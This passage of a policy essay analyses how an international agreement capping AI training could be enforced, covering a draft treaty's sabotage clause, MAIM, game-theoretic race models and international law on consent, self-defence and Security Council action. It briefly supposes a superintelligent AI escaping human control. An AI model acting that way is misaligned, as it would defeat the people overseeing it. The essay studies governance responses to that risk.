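So in the ordinary case the deadlines make it reasonable for A to wait for a ruling, as Scher and colleagues intend. But A does not have to wait. Article XII requires milder measures before sabotage, but its list of examples includes neither the request for clarification nor the inspection. The notes to Article XI express the hope that the short deadlines will lead parties to hold off, but acknowledge that no agreement can stop a state from doing what it considers necessary for its own security.

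### The same hall as an emergency

Now suppose the engineer got the date wrong. On Monday morning, A learns that the run began weeks ago and will finish on Wednesday night. If the Executive Council approved an inspection by Monday evening, inspectors could be inside by Tuesday evening, a day before the run ends. A's ministers don't believe that Washington and Beijing will agree within hours. They call the situation time-sensitive and disable the hall that night.

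The exception for emergencies changes the process. The draft does not define "emergency", and no one else has to agree that this is one.

| Safeguard | Ordinary case | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Credible evidence | A judges | A judges |
| Sanctions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN | Some such measure has to come first | A can skip them |
| B's explanation | Due within 5 days if A raises a concern | A need not ask |
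| Inspection | Access within 24 hours of the Council's call, if A requests it and the Council agrees | A need not ask |
| Necessity and proportionality | A judges first, the Council reviews later | The same |
| Public statement | At the start, or as soon as security permits | The same |
| Review by the Council | After the action | After the action |

In the last column, A acts on its own judgement alone, and explanations and a review come after the hall has stopped working. A can skip the steps most likely to expose a false alarm. If the hall in fact served banks, A may not find out until people in B can't get at their money.

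This is still somewhat better than unilateral action. A has to explain itself publicly, cannot occupy B's territory permanently, and may face penalties if it was wrong, so its ministers might examine the evidence more carefully before acting. But the improvement is smallest when A is in the greatest hurry, which is also when it is more likely to make mistakes.

A narrower exception would help. The agreement could let A act without an inspection only if the run would finish before inspectors could arrive, and could require A to show its evidence to at least one government outside its own alliance. Showing the evidence would take hours rather than days, though A would have to reveal some of its sources and B might get a warning. In this example, the narrower exception would have forced A to ask for Tuesday's inspection, and a sceptical foreign official might have noticed that the engineer had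 already been wrong once.

If B never signed, most of the procedure would not apply, even without an emergency. B would owe nobody an acknowledgement, an explanation or access to the hall, and would not have promised not to retaliate. Article XII would still apply to it. Leaving the agreement would not exempt B either. A withdrawing state has to give twelve months' notice, let the coalition remove or permanently disable its large chip clusters, and accept that other states may still take Protective Actions against it afterwards. Scher and colleagues argue that this is justified because ASI built anywhere would threaten everyone. If they are right about the danger, it is hard to see how an exemption for non-members could work. But these cases lack B's consent, which is supposed to distinguish enforcement from coercion.

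### A larger council

A different version, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, appears on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. It opens with a warning that its writers are not well versed in international law. Its *Article XII* uses "shall" more often but is otherwise nearly identical to the one in the November draft, and likewise lets a single party act without a vote.

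The institutions around that article are quite different. The website version has a fifteen-member Executive Council, made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others that the parties elect for two-year terms. A majority can approve a challenge inspection, so eight votes are enough when everyone is present, and no country can veto an inspection of its own data centres. The Council must also report to a conference of all the parties after reviewing a Protective Action. A finding that A had acted wrongly would therefore need a majority and would reach every government that had signed.

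The two versions also differ in who receives information. In the November draft, the Technical Body passes everything it learns to the United States and China, which also run their own verification. Other parties have no such guarantee, although Article XII gives them the same right to act. A middle-sized country in A's position might therefore have to decide on sabotage knowing less than the United States or China. In the website version, if the treaty's agency determines that a declared training run breaks the rules, it must give all parties enough information to judge for themselves. This would stop two governments from monopolizing the evidence about declared halls, though it would not help with an undeclared one.

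Scher and colleagues prefer a small council because it can change the rules quickly and because no AI agreement can work without the United States and China. Those two countries would also be more likely to join a body they control. The larger council guards better against false alarms and self-interested claims, but it is somewhat slower and less secret. Under either version, A can disable the hall before the council has met.

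### Sabotage inside a halt

In May 2025, Barnett and Scher treated sabotage and agreement as two separate futures. The first, Threat of Sabotage, is much like MAIM. In the second, Off Switch and Halt, states build the technical, legal and institutional means to stop dangerous AI development everywhere, then halt it, perhaps for decades.

Apart from the risk of war, the two scenarios differ in the danger of losing control of AI, which Barnett and Scher rated as medium under threats of sabotage and low under a halt. They rated the other two dangers, misuse and authoritarian lock-in, the same in both. They considered loss of control more of a danger under a sabotage regime because states would mostly worry about each other's power. If the United States and China reassured each other that neither would seek dominance, they would have less reason to interfere, and both could still rush towards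 ASI because it was profitable. An agreed ceiling would apply even to friendly states. Anyone who thinks that ASI is dangerous whoever builds it should find this a stronger argument for an agreement than any argument about the rules for sabotage.

For threats of sabotage to work, A has to discover and disable B's project within what Barnett and Scher call the breakout time, the time B needs to advance secretly beyond the permitted level. If A typically needs six weeks to notice a hidden run and two more to prepare an operation, a breakout time of seven weeks is too short. States could lengthen the breakout time by dismantling data centres, and could notice violations sooner by letting each other inspect. They could also agree not to put data centres in bunkers or on submarines. Barnett and Scher observe that with enough such measures, a sabotage regime would resemble an Off Switch.

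An agreed halt also needs some features of the sabotage regime. Barnett and Scher left open who should be able to order a halt, and mentioned the American government, the Security Council and a coalition of states as possibilities. Both then worked on the November draft, which lets any party act against a violator and whose notes describe deterrence as core to the agreement's effectiveness. The draft therefore combines the two scenarios by backing the ceiling and inspections of a halt with a threat of sabotage that each state can carry out on its own.

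A serious argument for leaving the decision with individual states is that it makes the threat of enforcement more credible and probably makes the agreement easier to join. If A needed the Council's approval, a state friendly to B could block a justified operation. A government that believed a successful violation could kill its entire population would be reluctant to sign an agreement that might oblige it not to intervene.

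The same freedom makes the agreement riskier for B, even if B is honest. B has to accept that any other party, including its worst enemy, may use secret evidence to decide that one of B's data centres is illegal and disable it, and that B should not retaliate. Supporters of an agreed limit can offer B inspections that would clear its name, and these work well in the ten-week case, but the offer would be better if A had to wait for the result before acting.

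## The case against relying on sabotage at all

Suppose State A waits, as the agreement requires, until inspectors confirm that the hall in State B houses an illegal training run and the governing council votes to disable it. The operation might still fail, B might restart the run somewhere else, and B's generals would still have to decide how to respond. Critics who would not rely on sabotage under any arrangement worry mostly about problems like these, which a vote does little to solve. Their reasons differ, and some of their arguments depend on opposite forecasts of how ASI would arrive.

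### What an agreement can repair

The objection by Rehman and colleagues, that B loses its programme whether it halts or is sabotaged, is stronger against unilateral threats than against an agreed limit. In the earlier illustration, with 100 to gain from ASI and 1 to lose from a ruined run, racing was worthwhile for B if its chance of success was above about 1%. Under an agreed limit, B also gains from halting, because A halts as well. If A's restraint is worth 20 to B, and would end once A caught B cheating, racing is worthwhile only if B's chance of success is above about 21%. But B has more to lose only because A has given something up, and the council's power to approve sabotage does not raise the threshold any further.

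Mazarr, who co-wrote the commentary, later summarized its other objections. Neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. Intelligence on a rival's progress would probably not be reliable enough to justify starting a war. And a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could prevent the attack, so the threat gives states a reason to race. An agreed limit helps with the first problem when the violation is small. If inspectors are already watching B's other data centres, A has to disable only the hall. But a council resolution would not make B's sites easier to hit if there were hundreds of them and B had thrown the inspectors out.

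In their joint article, Wildeford and Delaney compared MAIM with nuclear deterrence in more detail. They argued that nuclear deterrence worked because a nuclear attack is unmistakable, visible on its way, and easy to trace to the attacker. The victim's weapons would survive and almost certainly reach their targets, nobody expects a warhead to launch on its own, and both sides understand all this. They found each of these features missing or doubtful in MAIM.

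A written ceiling would supply some of them. B could no longer creep towards ASI in steps too small to provoke a response, because every party would know that any run above the ceiling was a violation. The ceiling might also change what governments consider normal. Wildeford and Delaney point out that training an AI model is currently an ordinary business activity, while firing missiles at a data centre is outrageous. Inspections would make projects easier to see, although AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) warns that MAIM's supporters underestimate how hard it is to observe a rival's progress. But a ceiling on computation measures danger only roughly. Delaney notes elsewhere that there is no discrete threshold for ASI and that power depends on the gap between countries' capabilities. B could use better algorithms to open up a gap without exceeding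 the ceiling.

Sabotage itself may fail because B can rebuild a ruined data centre, move the training run to another one, spread it across several, or build the next data centre underground. B can also deter A from attacking. Wildeford and Delaney interpret the 2018 American nuclear posture review to mean that the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with a nuclear strike. Chinese leaders who believed this might prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war, and leave the American project alone. The council's approval might win A some diplomatic support, but B could still retaliate with missiles.

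In a comment below the article, a defender of MAIM replied that fully automated AI research would probably take months, which would give rivals time to notice and disrupt it. The commenter also suggested that stealing a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training, is arguably a form of sabotage because it narrows the gap between rivals. This point supports the critics as much as it supports MAIM, because a state that can steal a rival's model doesn't need to bomb the rival's data centre to stay level. For anyone who worries mainly about losing control of AI, though, theft makes the problem worse, because two governments then have the dangerous system.

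### Making an attack less tempting

A government might attack a rival's AI project because it fears what the project will produce and thinks an attack will work. RAND researchers have proposed two strategies that address both the fear and the expectation of success without threats of sabotage.

In an example with invented numbers, A's ministers expect B's finished system to do A 100 units of harm, and expect retaliation for attacking the project to do 30. An attack with a 60% chance of success would prevent 60 units of harm on average, so it looks worthwhile. If B makes its project resilient enough to cut that chance to 25%, the attack would prevent only 25 units, and A should hold off. A should also hold off if the chance stays at 60% but A develops defences that reduce the harm from B's system to 40, because the attack would then prevent only 24. Either state can therefore make an attack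 less likely by improving its own defences.

Frelinger and Mueller's AGI Rideout strategy combines these two measures. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do most of the work people do with their minds. "Rideout" is a term from nuclear planning, where a force that can ride out an attack survives it and can still respond. Under the strategy, the United States would make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter the military capabilities that rivals might gain from AI. The purpose is to avoid a strategic disaster at whatever speed AI develops, and to leave the government with as many options as possible afterwards, rather than to win the race or slow it.

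Mazarr calls his version Resilient Equilibrium and gives more weight to reassurance. He admits that the United States and China trust each other too little for pledges not to attack to be enough, but he thinks the two governments could build on such pledges, for instance by working together to stop terrorists from using AI to make biological weapons. The United States would also avoid using its new capabilities in ways that suggest it wants to subjugate others. Better intelligence would reduce guesswork for both governments, and steady investment would keep the United States from falling so far behind that it felt desperate.

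Mazarr's plan centres on resilience, which includes protecting data centres and power grids, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and a broad effort to keep AI systems under control. Mazarr argues that MAIM reverses the lesson of the Cold War, because nuclear peace depended on a secure ability to retaliate, not on constant readiness to strike first.

The plan makes most sense if ASI arrives gradually, as Mazarr expects. He thinks it will emerge from a thousand small advances, in some fields long before others, and that countries will need years to turn many of them into weapons or wealth. In that world, no government faces a single moment after which everything is lost. Hendrycks and Khoja expect automated AI research to produce such a moment. Mazarr concedes that a single, profound threshold could change both sides' calculations, and that perceptions matter at least as much as reality. He says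 his strategy has "shock absorbers" for that case, but they would help much less if B's new system could defeat A's defences within weeks.

Loss of control is a more serious difficulty. The measures that protect B's hall from A's missiles also protect a training run that might kill everyone, and the Rideout strategy does not try to slow such a run. A strong defence can reassure a government that fears only a rival's power, but not one that fears the technology itself, because that government needs the run to stop.

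Resilience can also make a limit harder to enforce. The concealment that Mazarr recommends would conflict with the declarations and monitoring in the draft by Scher and colleagues. States could make their data centres resilient and still allow monitoring if they strengthened them without hiding them. B might give the hall spare power lines and air defences and still let inspectors in every month. Its neighbours would know what it was doing but could no longer easily stop it, so they would have to rely on B's willingness to comply.

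### The race as a trust dilemma

*The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that B would want to comply if it understood its own interests. For the sake of argument, the paper accepts two assumptions from people who want the United States to race for ASI: that ASI would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments are rational and know this. It argues that if both are true, racing is extremely dangerous even for the winner. Rivals might attack the project, for much the same reasons that MAIM's supporters give. An AI system that could defeat every army would be a catastrophe if it escaped control, and the very rapid progress needed to produce it would leave little time to make it safe. The few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which would make a coup much easier.

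Katzke and Futerman therefore give the two states payoffs like these, where higher is better:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | A gets 10, B gets 10 | A gets 0, B gets 2 |
| **A races** | A gets 2, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

If A expects B to hold back, A does better by holding back too, with a payoff of 10 instead of 2. If A expects B to race, A does better by racing, with a payoff of 1 instead of 0. Mutual restraint and an all-out race are both stable, because neither state gains by being the only one to change course. This is a trust dilemma. Both states prefer mutual restraint, and to hold back, each needs only enough confidence that the other will too.

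The result depends entirely on the 2, which represents the claim that winning the race alone would be much worse than not having a race. If we replace it with 12, each state does better by racing whatever the other does. The table then becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race although both would prefer a halt.

How much trust the states need also depends on the payoff of 2 for racing alone. With the payoffs in the table, A should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one-in-nine chance that B will hold back too. Katzke and Futerman conclude that verification could work even if it were far from perfect. But if racing alone were worth 9, the chance would have to be more than one in two, even though the game would still be a trust dilemma.

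One of their examples requires much more confidence than the table does. In it, the United States is about to build ASI and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build ASI, which it considers just as bad. A government that cares only about survival will go ahead. To make holding back the safer choice, inspections would have to reduce the chance of a Chinese ASI to below 10%. But the example leaves out the risk of war. If racing also carried a 15% chance of a ruinous war, the total risk of racing would be about 24%, and the United States should hold back even without inspections. Whether a government holds back therefore depends heavily on how likely it thinks such a war is.

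Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, work out where one game turns into the other. In their model, one of two countries is certain to build AGI. The winner gains W, the other country gains L, and if either of them hurries, both pay a cost c for the added danger. Two countries moving at the same speed each have an even chance of winning, and a careful country racing against a hasty one wins with probability x, which is below one half. By hurrying alone, a country raises its chance of winning from 0.5 to 1 − x. Hurrying therefore pays if

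(0.5 − x)(W − L) > c.

If winning is worth 100, losing is worth 20 and x is 0.3, the left side is 16. The countries are then in a prisoner's dilemma if the shared cost is 10, but if it is 25, mutual caution becomes stable, although a race by both remains stable too. Abraham and colleagues do not say which of these situations the world is in.

*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) reaches a bleaker result. In its simplest model, the United States and China would grow fastest by cooperating, but each does better by sabotaging the other, regardless of what the other does. Powerful new weapons, repeated rounds and the option of striking first all make the outcome worse. Cooperation becomes possible once the model includes dangers that accumulate for everyone, such as misuse and loss of control. All three analyses therefore make restraint depend on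 states' fear of a disaster that would hurt them too, and mathematics cannot establish whether governments have that fear.

### One government that is not afraid

If even one side doubts the dangers of ASI, the game is no longer a trust dilemma. Suppose A accepts every warning, but B's leaders think the dangers are exaggerated and would value winning the race at 15. B will race whether or not A does. Once A knows this, its best response is to race too, despite its fear of ASI, because racing gives it 1 and holding back gives it 0. Better inspections would only confirm that B is racing. Abraham and colleagues list differing perceptions among the limitations of their model for this reason.

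Katzke and Futerman have a partial answer. They wrote for people who already believe that ASI would be decisive, and a government that doubts this has no military reason to race for it. But a government can believe ASI would be decisive and still doubt that racing for it is dangerous. It might trust its engineers to control the system, its generals to deter an attack and its officials not to stage a coup. Such a government is confident, not irrational, and an agreement needs some way to influence it.

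B might also not think it is racing. Katzke and Futerman believe that states could verify a ban on ASI because an ASI project would be easy to tell apart from most civilian AI and would not yet be part of the economy. They do not expect arms control to work for AI in general, because inspectors would have to see too much of a country's military and commercial activity. Their argument fits a sudden leap to ASI through one enormous project. If Mazarr is right and ASI comes through a long series of small advances, companies will sell many of those advances along the way, and A will see a bid for ASI in what B's government considers a successful software industry.

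Opponents of sabotage can try to argue that if AI progress is gradual, no single training run justifies an attack, and that if it is sudden, all governments have reason to hold back. But neither restraint nor resilience deals very well with the case in which progress is sudden and one government is not afraid of it.

### Enforcement without force

Katzke and Futerman expect an agreement to need little enforcement, and they suggest that the prospect of war over an ASI project may be "enforcement enough". But then the peaceful outcome they expect still depends partly on the threat of force. Racing alone scores only 2 partly because rivals might attack. If every state credibly renounced sabotage, that score would rise and states would be more tempted to cheat.

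Sanctions can bring the value of racing back down. Since the sceptical B values racing alone at 15 and mutual restraint at 10, a penalty worth 6 would make restraint its better choice if A also held back. B's leaders would not have to believe that ASI is dangerous, only that the penalty would outweigh what they gained by building it. Sanctions should therefore work best on a government that wants ASI for profit or prestige. They would probably do little to sway a government that thinks it needs ASI to survive, which would need evidence that its rivals have stopped. Katzke and Futerman say that no realistic commitment between states could change the payoffs when survival is at stake, and a trade embargo seems unlikely to do better.

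The concentrated supply of AI chips offers more specific leverage. The United States has already used export controls to restrict strategic competitors' access to advanced technology. An agreement could make this a general rule: countries that admit inspectors can buy chips, spare parts and technical support, and countries that refuse cannot. B would then have a reason to cooperate before anyone suspected it of anything. If the hall turned out to serve banks, suppliers could resume deliveries the next day, whereas a bombed building would have to be rebuilt. However, chip makers would lose sales, and B would try to smuggle chips or learn to make its own. The rule would also have less effect on a country already under an embargo, although suppliers could offer to lift the embargo in exchange for inspections.

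Another penalty is to start racing again. In a second model by Abraham and colleagues, the two countries choose their speed in every round, AGI might arrive in any of them, and both earn ordinary profits from AI until it does. If one country speeds up, the other does too and never slows down again. This threat can keep both countries careful if slow development is more profitable in the meantime and they expect that time to be long. With a 10% chance of AGI each year, they can expect an average of nine years of ordinary profits first. With a 50% chance, the average is one year, so a country that cheats has much less to lose. The threat is therefore weakest when AGI is close, and carrying it out restarts the race that the agreement was meant to prevent.

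Softer enforcement generally takes time. Cutting off B's chip supply would keep B from building a second hall, but the 5,000 chips in the first would keep working, and few governments give in to sanctions within ten weeks. Suppliers can make a hidden cluster harder to assemble by tracking chips from the day they sell them. If B assembles one anyway and the run will finish on Wednesday, a government that has ruled out sabotage will have to let it finish.

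## Can an AI agreement make sabotage lawful?

Suppose A has not ruled out sabotage, and its ministers ask their lawyers whether the agreement allows them to disable the hall. Without an agreement, A would have little legal basis for doing so, because nobody has attacked it and the Security Council has not authorized the operation. The agreement could help A's case if B signed it, because B has then broken a promise and may have consented to the operation in advance. If B never signed, the agreement changes very little.

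### Consent given in advance

A government can invite foreign troops onto its territory without anyone breaking the UN Charter. Corten explains in *Intervention by Invitation* that Article 2(4) prohibits only force by one state against another, so an operation with the host's consent does not infringe its independence. Usually the host asks for help in a crisis that has already begun, as Mali's interim president did before French troops arrived in 2013. Under an AI agreement, B would instead have to consent, perhaps years beforehand, to sabotage of its own facilities that it will probably oppose when it happens.

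Lawyers argued about this kind of consent in July 2023, when soldiers in Niger overthrew the elected president and ECOWAS, a bloc of West African states, threatened to use force. Under a 1999 protocol that Niger had accepted, ECOWAS may intervene if someone overthrows an elected government. Buchan and Tsagourias (2023), in *Intervention by invitation and the scope of state consent*, argue that accepting the protocol was sufficient consent. A treaty binds a state whoever governs it, and a state that regrets signing can withdraw through the treaty's own procedure. If ECOWAS also needed consent at the time of the intervention, the clause would be useless, because no junta would invite an army to remove it. Opinio Juris' *An Option for ECOWAS* (2024) also concludes that force under such a treaty is generally lawful.

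The Institut de Droit International, a society of international lawyers, takes the opposite view in its *10th Commission* (2011), a text on military assistance. It requires a fresh request in each case, even if a treaty already provides for assistance, and lets the state withdraw its consent at any time. Just Security's *An International Law Assessment of ECOWAS’ Threat to Use Force in Niger* takes a position in between, treating advance consent as valid until the state revokes it, which it may do at any time. Both Just Security and Buchan and Tsagourias rely on a 2005 judgment in which the International Court of Justice considered Congo's withdrawal of its consent to Ugandan troops, but they disagree about whether a state can withdraw consent given in a formal treaty as easily as other consent.

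If Buchan and Tsagourias are right, B's consent binds it until it has left the agreement, which takes twelve months under the draft by Scher and colleagues. If A needs a fresh request from B, it won't get one. On the intermediate view, B can cancel its consent with a phone call, so A has a legal reason to strike before B knows anything is wrong. That would be perverse, because A would improve its legal position by skipping the questions and inspections that might reveal a false alarm.

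Buchan and Tsagourias make a good case, but it fits ECOWAS better than the AI draft. They stress that ECOWAS has its own decision-making bodies, one of which can authorize intervention by a two-thirds majority. Article 4(h) of the African Union's Constitutive Act similarly lets the Union intervene in a member state over war crimes, genocide or crimes against humanity, but only after its Assembly decides to. Under both arrangements, states have agreed to accept a collective decision, whereas Article XII of the AI draft leaves the decision to any single party. The African examples support council-approved enforcement much better than self-judged enforcement. Council-approved enforcement might also be easier to reconcile with Article 53 of the UN Charter, because Buchan and Tsagourias argue that a regional body does not need the Security Council's authorization if the target state has consented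 by treaty.

But these clauses have almost no record of use. In 2015 the African Union threatened to send peacekeepers to Burundi under Article 4(h), then backed down after Burundi refused them. Buchan and Tsagourias attribute this to doubts about whether the situation was grave enough, not about whether Burundi had consented. They may be right, but the episode is weak evidence that the intervention would have been lawful, because it never happened.

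### Cyprus in 1974

The Cyprus case is closer to self-judged enforcement. In 1960 Britain, Greece and Turkey guaranteed the independence and constitution of the new Republic of Cyprus. Article IV of their Treaty of Guarantee required them to consult one another about any breach. If they could not act together, each reserved the right "to take action with the sole aim of re-establishing" the agreed state of affairs. On 15 July 1974, Greece's military rulers organized a coup in Cyprus. Turkey's prime minister flew to London two days later to seek joint action. Britain declined, and Turkish forces attacked on 20 July.

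*International Law on the Turkish Military Intervention of Cyprus* (Kareklas, 2022) argues that the treaty gave Turkey no right to intervene militarily. According to an account it cites, based on interviews with Greek negotiators, Turkey wanted the text to mention military action, and Greece objected that only the Security Council could permit it, if anyone could. They settled on "action", which each side could interpret as it liked. Yet when members of parliament asked the British foreign secretary whether Britain had a right to use force under the same article, he answered, "I dare say legally we had". The Security Council demanded an end to foreign military intervention without ruling on whether the treaty was valid.

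The Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe at first said that Turkey had exercised a treaty right by landing. It dropped that view after Turkey launched a second offensive in August, and Turkish troops are still in northern Cyprus. The words "sole aim" did little to restrain Turkey, because Turkey decided for itself what that aim required. Under the AI draft, A would likewise decide for itself, at least at first, how the limits on its aims applied.

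The draft is clearer than the Cyprus treaty in one respect, because Article XII expressly includes military action to destroy AI hardware. But the parties never plainly consent to such action on their own territory. They promise not to treat it as aggression or respond with reprisals, and a lawyer could argue that this amounts to consent. If the drafters want to rely on consent, they should write it into the agreement, along with who may invoke it and how a party can withdraw it.

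### When a treaty is void

Even clear consent may be invalid if it was coerced. Article 52 of the 1969 Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties voids any treaty procured by threatening or using force in violation of the UN Charter. This is a problem for supporters of MAIM who hope that threats will lead to an agreement. If A tells B to sign or lose its data centres, and B signs, B can later argue that it never validly agreed.

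Ordinary pressure does not invalidate an agreement. Cyprus complained that other countries had imposed the 1960 treaties on it. In answer to this, the Turkish Ministry of Foreign Affairs has published a legal argument that unequal bargaining power is not coercion. The source is partisan, but the point is sound. If A offers B advanced chips for signing, or refuses to sell them unless B signs, the agreement is still valid.

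Article 53 raises a harder problem because it voids any treaty that conflicted, when concluded, with a peremptory norm. Such norms are rules so fundamental that states cannot contract out of them. The International Law Commission, the UN body that helps codify international law, called the Charter's ban on force a "conspicuous example" of one. Kareklas concludes that even an express treaty right to unilateral intervention would be void.

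Buchan and Tsagourias deny that the ban is peremptory, which is a minority view. They also argue that whether it is peremptory makes no difference, because the ban does not cover force to which a state has consented. This argument is more persuasive, because if consent never mattered, no government could lawfully invite an ally's army to help it. But it assumes that an old promise still counts as consent when the government now objects, and lawyers disagree about that.

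If the parties lost this argument, Article 44 of the Vienna Convention would prevent them from striking out Article XII and keeping the rest of the agreement, so the training ceiling and the inspections would also be void. It would be safer to put the permission to use force in a separate protocol. ECOWAS put its right to intervene in a protocol rather than in its founding treaty, though probably not for this reason.

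### When B never signed

Under Article 34 of the Vienna Convention, a treaty creates no obligations for a state that has not consented to it. If every country except B joined the agreement, B would still be free to train whatever it liked, and nobody would have its permission to interfere. The parties can promise not to punish A for disabling the hall, but they cannot waive B's protection from force.

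Under Article 103 of the UN Charter, a member's obligations under the Charter prevail over conflicting obligations under another international agreement. The AI agreement therefore wouldn't take priority over Article 2(4), even if A's lawyers argued that it is newer and more specialized. Strictly speaking, the two texts don't conflict, because Article XII permits sabotage without requiring it, so A can comply with both by not sabotaging the hall.

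A limit on training might eventually become customary law, which forms when states follow a practice because they believe the law requires it. Customary law binds even states that never signed an agreement, except those that consistently objected while the rule was forming, as B surely would. Even if the limit did bind B, it would only make B's training run unlawful, and A would still need a separate legal basis for using force to stop it.

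### Self-defence and the imminence test

Scher and colleagues base Article XII on self-defence, which does not depend on B's consent. The article adds that, because of the scale and speed of the danger, self-defence "may require pre-emptive actions". But A has the same right of self-defence with or without an AI agreement. The parties to an AI agreement could agree on how to interpret the UN Charter, but their interpretation would settle the matter only if all 193 parties to the Charter agreed. A statement by forty governments that ASI threatens everyone would be evidence of what they believe, and it would carry much more weight if nearly every country joined.

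The best argument for a looser test is that Webster's requirement of an immediate threat assumes that a state can wait and still defend itself. In 2012 Daniel Bethlehem, a former legal adviser to the British Foreign Office, proposed a wider test for attacks by terrorist groups, and the British government later endorsed it. The test depends on how likely an attack is, how much harm it would do, and whether there will be another chance to stop it. An ASI project might score very high on the last two, because it could do enormous harm and A's chance to stop it ends with the training run. Grimal and Pollard (2022), in *Embodied Artificial Intelligence and Jus ad Bellum Necessity*, go further and defend pre-emptive force against grave threats that are not imminent. They write about AI systems that would authorize such force, and they admit that their position is "highly provocative".

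The usual objection is that each government would estimate the likelihood and the harm for itself, and could justify almost any attack by imagining enough harm. B could use the same test. If B learned that A was preparing to destroy the hall, it might strike first and claim that its last chance to defend itself was passing.

Even Bethlehem's test requires somebody to be planning an attack, and B may be reckless without planning one. Corn and Jensen, two American law professors writing in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume* (2024), concluded that China's development of AI was extremely unlikely to count as an imminent armed attack on the United States. They were looking for lawful ways to slow China down, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the difficulty of claiming self-defence. But they did not consider ASI, and A would have a better case if it had evidence that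 B planned to use the finished system to disarm A.

Scher and colleagues also cite precedents, but only some had the Security Council's authority. The Council imposed the sanctions on Iran and ordered the weapons inspections in Iraq. It did not authorize the reported American and Israeli cyberattack on Iran's centrifuges or the airstrikes of June 2025. States sometimes carry out such operations, but that alone does not make them lawful. The law might become more permissive if states kept doing this and others accepted their reasons. But the Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint* describes the American and Israeli strikes on Iran in February 2026 as a breakdown of the rules, not a new version of them.

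### Countermeasures and cyber operations

A breach of the agreement gives A some legal options short of force. A state that has been wronged may take countermeasures, which are steps that would otherwise be illegal, to make the wrongdoer comply. For instance, A might suspend deliveries it had promised under a trade treaty. Corn and Jensen found that AI research will usually not be a wrong against another country, so A normally has no grounds for countermeasures. But B does commit a wrong against A if it exceeds a ceiling it has accepted under the agreement.

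A might not have to prove special injury either. The International Law Commission's 2001 articles on state responsibility allow every party to respond to a violation of a treaty under which one party's violation radically changes the position of all the others. The Commission gives disarmament treaties as an example. A treaty limiting AI training would probably qualify, because the other parties are holding back only on the understanding that B is too.

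Countermeasures may not include the threat or use of force. The UN Charter permits force only in self-defence or through the Security Council, and if a broken treaty were enough to justify it, one state could attack another for exceeding a fishing quota. A's measures must also be proportionate, must aim at compliance and not punishment, and should be reversible as far as possible. A normally has to ask B to comply and offer to negotiate first, although it can take urgent steps to protect its rights. It must also keep following the agreement's own dispute procedure.

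Under these rules, a cyber operation that pauses the training run but leaves B's equipment intact is easier to defend than one that ruins the chips, unless the hall does serve banks and the pause causes serious harm to the public. Corn and Jensen think that most cyber operations, even disruptive ones, fall below the level of force. They note that many people consider the attack on Iran's centrifuges, which damaged machinery, a use of force, although no state has officially called it one.

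An operation below the level of force can still be unlawful. The principle of non-intervention forbids a state to coerce another on matters that the other is entitled to decide for itself. If B never signed the agreement, the size of its training runs is probably such a matter. If B accepted a ceiling, it has given up some of that freedom, and A can also defend the operation as a countermeasure. France holds that a cyber operation can violate its sovereignty even without force or coercion, while Britain does not recognize sovereignty as a separate rule. Corn and Jensen are closer to the British view and believe that a carefully limited operation might break no rule even without an agreement, but A would be unwise to count on that.

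An agreement therefore helps A most with cyber operations that B can recover from. Such operations may gain time for an inspection, but they will not stop B permanently.

### What a Security Council mandate adds

A mandate removes most of these difficulties, because nearly every state is a UN member and has already agreed to carry out the Security Council's decisions. This applies even if B never signed the AI agreement or has withdrawn its consent. Article 103 now favours A, since the duty to obey the Council prevails over other treaties. In 1992 the International Court of Justice took this view at a preliminary stage, when Libya relied on an aviation treaty to resist a Council demand that it hand over two bombing suspects.

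The Council would first have to find a threat to the peace under Article 39. It could do so even if B had no hostile plans. In 2014 it determined that the Ebola outbreak in Africa was a threat to international peace and security, although no government had intended the outbreak. A training run that might escape human control could qualify by similar reasoning, if enough members believed the warning.

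Under Article 41, the Council could then order every state to stop supplying B with chips, spare parts and technical help. The article also lets it interrupt "means of communication", which could include the hall's internet connection. Cutting the connection would stop outsiders from using the hall's computers, but a run that needs only the chips and data inside the building might continue. Because Article 41 covers any measure that does not involve armed force, the Council could probably also authorize a cyber operation to pause the run. Governments that would never support an airstrike might vote for such an operation.

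If those measures were not enough, Article 42 would allow military action. The resolution could name the hall, set a deadline for B to admit inspectors, and end the permission once the chips were under seal. B would have no right of self-defence against an operation that stayed within those terms. Vague wording would risk a dispute like the one over Iraq, where governments disagreed about whether an old authorization had revived.

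The Council can also make rules before a crisis. In April 2004 it unanimously adopted Resolution 1540, which required all states to keep nuclear, chemical and biological weapons away from non-state actors such as terrorist groups. States had to pass and enforce laws against these groups acquiring such weapons, secure dangerous materials, and control their borders and exports. These duties also bound countries that had never joined the relevant weapons treaties. A similar resolution on AI could require every state to register large chip clusters, control chip exports and punish unlicensed training.

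But Resolution 1540 did not authorize force against states that failed to comply. Britain, one of its sponsors, told the other Council members that enforcement would need a new decision, and the sponsors removed a reference to interdiction at China's request. The resolution calls on states to cooperate against trafficking in ways consistent with international law, so it gives them no new right to seize a foreign ship or enter a foreign laboratory. A similar resolution on AI would make A's complaint about the hall much stronger, but A would have to return to the Council before using force.

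Resolution 1540 would also be an imperfect model for AI because it defines a non-state actor as someone acting without the lawful authority of any state. If the Council copied that definition, the rules would cover a criminal group with a hidden data centre but not a company whose training run B had licensed. To cover the company as well, the Council would have to regulate what governments may build, and governments with AI projects would be reluctant to agree.

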